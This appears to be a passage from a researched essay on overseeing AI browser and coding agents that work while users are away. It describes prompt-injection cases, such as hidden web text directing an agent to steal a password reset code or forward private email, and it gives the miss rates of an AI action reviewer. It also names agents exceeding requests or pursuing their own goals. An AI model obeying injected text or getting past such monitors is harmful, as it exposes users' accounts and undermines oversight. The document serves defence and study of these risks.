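Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, agree that constant approval leads to habit and fatigue, and that people should focus on checking actions that are hard to reverse before they happen. They are more concerned about the rest of the oversight work. Somebody still has to decide what the agent may access, keep enough evidence to notice mistakes, judge the result and repair any damage. When the user leaves, much of this work passes to the software around the model.

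They identify two ways in which the checking can then weaken. The short summary of a run of many steps may omit the step that mattered. And, as with the completion reports discussed earlier, the system that did the work may also judge it.

To see how well outsiders can follow this work, Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public documents about agents for each stage that a delegated action should pass through. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. The table shows how many documents described each stage clearly, alongside what Google describes for auto browse.

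| Stage | Clear in how many of 63 documents | Auto browse, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 17 | User approves a plan, and Gemini chooses the sites |
| Action | 40 | Agent works on web pages in its own tab |
| Record | 37 | Chat, and marked sites in the browsing history |
| Pause before a consequential action | 6 | Confirmation or takeover for listed actions, without a guarantee |
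| Independent check of the result | 4 | None described |
| Repair | 2 | User can stop or take over, but Google describes no undo |
| Challenge | 1 | User can report a problem to Google |

These counts show what a reader can establish from public information, and a user deciding whether to leave an agent alone is in the same position. We can't tell from them how many systems lack such controls, because one person did the coding, the researchers deliberately chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and many of the papers were about something else.

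Browser work makes these stages harder to connect because one job can cross several organisations' systems. A single sign-in may give the agent access to more of a company's systems than the task needs. If something goes wrong, the user may be able to undo a change on one site only after another site has already sent a message about it. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore pause the agent before the submission that matters and show the user which records will change.

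Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator loses practice and awareness of the situation, and is least prepared when a rare problem requires them to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user approves quickly, especially when the agent's explanation is fluent. If the company counts those approvals as successes, it may end up training agents to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would lead users to check even less. The researchers present this as a risk and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

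Much of the evidence concerns programming, writing and AI advice, so it applies only partly to browsers. A programmer who stops writing code may lose the skill needed to judge it. Browser users can still read the date on a hotel booking, but they lose context, such as what the alternatives cost.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their argument is stronger for bookings than for price comparisons, which still leave the user with a result to judge.

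Their remedies include planting known errors to test whether overseers are paying attention, scheduling breaks and rotating people between tasks. Most of these need an employer, but a household could use one of them, writing down a judgment before seeing the agent's. Someone who notes that the groceries should cost about $24 is more likely to question a total of $35. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, so companies that sell convenience may be slow to add such steps.

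### What people do when they review or supervise an agent

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, ran a three-month study of checking after the fact. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, which nobody could have reviewed properly in real time.

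Over twelve weeks, that minimum is 480 reviews. If each interaction was a separate conversation and no two tutors chose the same one, the reviews would have covered about 19% of the total. Reviewing afterwards was manageable because the tutors could skip most of the material.

The tutors had enough time and freedom, but they found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. Tutors were unsure what standard to apply, and one noticed that they had called the same kind of behaviour a problem in one chat and the opposite in another.

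The researchers then added features to the review page. Seven of the eight tutors valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, partly because they could pick more interesting ones. The filter made the work less dull, but interesting conversations aren't necessarily the most likely to contain a serious mistake. A browser user who reviewed tasks this way might check a holiday booking and skip a grocery order that had been going wrong for a month.

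The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught, and a learning assistant can't spend a student's money. A household has more reason to care and can see the effect of a new rule at the next delivery. But it has no weekly quota, and no colleagues will notice if it stops checking.

Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code show that as people gain experience, they more often let it run with all actions automatically approved, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeds 40% among people who have used it for 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% of conversation turns to about 9%.

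On a favourable reading, experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something looks wrong, which is roughly what defenders of delegation recommend. But some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, while those who approve each action can refuse it. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it. And the interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes went unnoticed.

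The figures also describe people who were available to interrupt. A programmer who turns off approvals but keeps glancing at the screen is still supervising. The rise in interruptions is therefore little reassurance about a browser task that runs unsupervised while the user is at dinner.

Neither constant watching nor later review is a reliable form of oversight. Faas and colleagues note that people's attention drifts when they monitor a system and little happens. Reviewing many finished tasks is more eventful but also more repetitive. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. A browser can reduce the effort of checking by showing the price and date next to the original request, but it can't make a user open the report.

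### Prompt injection when the user is away

An agent can make a mistake by accident, such as misreading a date, but in a prompt injection someone else tries to choose the mistake. Chen and colleagues explain that some of the material on a computer user's screen is more trustworthy than the rest. An agent may take in the user's request, ordinary page content and an attacker's text together, and has to work out which of them to obey.

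Google warns that the malicious text may be hidden from the user but visible to the agent. It could direct the agent to post private information from the user's email on a public website, or to forward messages to an outside service. In OpenAI's example, an agent looking for a restaurant finds a comment directing it to fetch a password reset code from the user's inbox and send the code to a malicious site.

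A person watching that restaurant search probably wouldn't see the instruction, but could see the agent open the inbox for no obvious reason, which is the kind of behaviour Anthropic tells users to look for. Once the task is over, the user has only the record, and may see a good restaurant recommendation with no mention of the inbox.

Occasional checks are unlikely to catch this. If the detour takes four turns of the agent's loop, or 40 seconds at the pace assumed earlier, a user who glances at the tab every five minutes has about a 13% chance of looking during that time. Stopping the agent afterwards doesn't bring back the code it has sent.

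Scheduled and event-triggered tasks add to the risk. An outsider who can trigger a task by email can do so in the middle of the night, and a recurring task that visits the same page gives an attacker repeated chances. Suppose an attack on the page works 1% of the time and the task runs weekly, with each run independent. The chance that the attack works at least once in a year is then 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%.

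A low attack success rate in a test doesn't necessarily mean a low risk for the user. The rate is the share of attempts that succeeded against a particular agent with particular safeguards. The user's risk also depends on how many malicious pages the agent visits, how often it returns to them and what it can do while logged in.

### Limits on sites

When the user is away, the simplest protection is to restrict where the agent can go. Google says Chrome limits Gemini to websites and actions relevant to the task, which is meant to protect data on unrelated sites.

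Other companies let users set some of the limits. MacStories reported that the agent in ChatGPT Work, the mode that uses OpenAI's cloud browser, asks by default before using a website. The user can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk. OpenAI discourages the third option, "Always allow". It also labels a similar setting in its Chrome extension an elevated risk, because it lets Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use websites without asking.

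According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude needs approval for every action on some websites. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a settings page where users can review the sites they have given standing permission, withdraw that permission and see their permission history. Checking this page every month or two would be useful.

A list of approved sites doesn't control what other people write on those sites. An email service may be on the list, but anyone who knows the user's address can send a message. Product reviews on the household's usual supermarket site also come from strangers. The list is most useful later in an attack, when the agent tries to send the stolen information to a site that isn't on it.

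OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says that instructions from a website, or from the tools ChatGPT uses on it, can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. ChatGPT asks the user immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. If the user is away and the rule works as intended, ChatGPT doesn't send the information until they answer.

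### A second model that checks actions

A company can also have another AI model inspect each risky action before the agent carries it out. Anthropic built such a check for Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. It guards against four causes of harm: an agent that goes beyond the request while trying to help, a mistake, a prompt injection and a model that pursues its own goals.

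One part of the system scans what Claude reads, including web pages, and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. Another model reviews actions that could do harm. It receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the pages and files Claude has read. A malicious page therefore can't give the reviewer instructions directly, and Claude's explanations can't influence its decision. If a user asked for a restaurant and Claude tries to send a password reset code to an unknown address, the reviewer can reject the action whatever caused it.

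The review has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no answer and is biased towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic measured the errors with and without the slower stage.

| Type of error | Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an action that went beyond the request | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
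| Missing an attempt to steal data | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage makes the system more convenient but less strict. If the same rates applied to the 32 turns in the Chicago comparison and errors were independent, the quick filter alone would block at least one harmless action in about 94% of jobs, and both stages together in about 12%. After a block, the Claude Code agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the job.

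The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Even 30% looks much better than the result for the paid testers, about 86% of whom let a dangerous command through. However, the two tests used different actions, and both come from Anthropic. Anthropic says the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. An absent user isn't doing that, so the fairer comparison for background work is with no check at all.

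In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. In a browser, a request to "sort out my trip" might look like permission to cancel a hotel. A user who expects to be away can reduce this problem by naming what the agent may cancel, buy or send.

A browser agent's actions are also harder to check than commands in a coding tool. A command often shows what it will do, but "click the blue button" doesn't show whether the button saves a draft or submits a payment. A reviewer may need to see the page to judge the click, but seeing it exposes the reviewer to whatever an attacker has written there. The software could pass along only selected facts, such as the site's address, the button's label and the total price, but the label itself may be misleading.

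These figures come from a coding agent with a reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a newer reviewer may do better. They also measure how often the reviewer misses a harmful action, not how often a malicious web page succeeds against Chrome, Comet or ChatGPT.

In auto mode, Claude stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If it is running without an interface where anyone could answer, the program ends the task. A browser could apply the same rule to a scheduled job that starts at night, and report in the morning why the job stopped.

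### Running without logins

An attacker can't use the agent to read an inbox that the agent can't open. Atlas, OpenAI's since-retired browser, offered a logged-out mode for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode didn't use any of the browser's existing cookies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* listed this mode as a safeguard, along with rules that prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions.

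The Chicago comparison would suit this mode, since the hotel prices and flights are public. The worst result would probably be a wrong price or a leak of any personal details the user had put in the request. The weekly grocery order wouldn't work, because the agent needs access to the user's supermarket account.

That limit is hard for a company to keep. OpenAI at first kept its cloud browser from signing in to websites, then allowed sign-ins in August 2026. The change made the browser useful for more tasks but also gave attackers more to target.

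A user can still divide the work by having an agent without logins compare flights while they are away, then signing in to book one themselves. This loses little on trips where member rates and saved traveller details don't matter much.

### Pausing unless the user watches

Atlas's agent also paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. ChatGPT agent's Watch Mode, described earlier, worked similarly.

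In Ars Technica's *We let OpenAI’s “Agent Mode” surf the web for us*, the tester asked Atlas to go through a week of work email and collect contact details for public relations staff in a spreadsheet. When the agent opened the mailbox, a warning appeared that ChatGPT would only work while the user viewed the tab. The tester had wanted to do other things online in the meantime, and wrote that the rule "kind of ruined the point".

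The example is a good test of the rule because there are strong reasons both for and against requiring someone to watch. A prompt injection could do harm when an agent reads a mailbox full of messages from strangers while logged in, but the job is long and dull, and few people would want to watch it. The warning required the tab to be in view, which a browser can detect, but that couldn't establish that the person was reading, since they could leave the mailbox on the screen and walk away.

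There is no sign that the rule survived when OpenAI retired Atlas and ChatGPT agent, although the old help page for ChatGPT agent still describes Watch Mode. OpenAI tells users of the newer cloud browser to approve access to a website if asked, follow progress in the conversation and review requests for confirmation. It also has users approve access to sites in the desktop app's built-in browser.

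OpenAI has therefore moved from requiring users to be present throughout a sensitive visit, as in Watch Mode, to asking them for a decision at particular moments. This lets agents work in the background on many more sites. It also removes the user's chance to notice something odd between those requests, such as the agent opening the wrong message before it asks about the right one.

A narrower watching rule might still be worthwhile. The agent could read public pages and prepare a draft while the user is away, then wait for the user to return before accessing a bank account or mailbox. The user would have to watch only part of the task, though that part could still take a long time if the agent had to read hundreds of emails.

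### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Google says the user is responsible but doesn't specify what kind of responsibility it means. Baum and colleagues distinguish having to answer for what an agent did from deserving blame for it. On their account, someone who sets an agent to work must be able to explain the limits they chose and how they checked the results. This holds even if they did nothing wrong and couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

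If the household that accidentally acquired a coffee subscription had set a weekly spending limit, banned subscriptions and checked the order history each Friday, it could defend its choices. It would still have to sort out the subscription, but hardly anyone would blame it. A household that gave the agent access to every account and never read a report would find its choices harder to defend. Setting limits that nobody enforces or keeping logs that nobody reads doesn't help, and Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre.

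A company that supplies an agent has its own obligation to make one that people can oversee, and an organisation that uses it has to assign someone competent to do so. By this standard, Google would have to answer for whether auto browse gives an absent user any workable way to check it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden now falls almost entirely on users, who are told to review and double-check but given few tools for doing it well. Google's help page states the company's position but doesn't settle who would be liable in a legal dispute.

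An agent may harm someone other than its user. Shi and DiFranzo point out that it may cancel another passenger's travel or change a colleague's record. The person affected can't see the agent's interface or its log, and may not know that an agent was involved. Only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly described a way to challenge a decision, and it was about contestable AI in general rather than a system that runs agents.

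If an agent working in a logged-in session cancels a hotel room that the account holder was going to share with a friend, the hotel's records will probably show that the account holder cancelled it. To find out what happened, the friend has to start by asking the account holder, who may not know about the cancellation.
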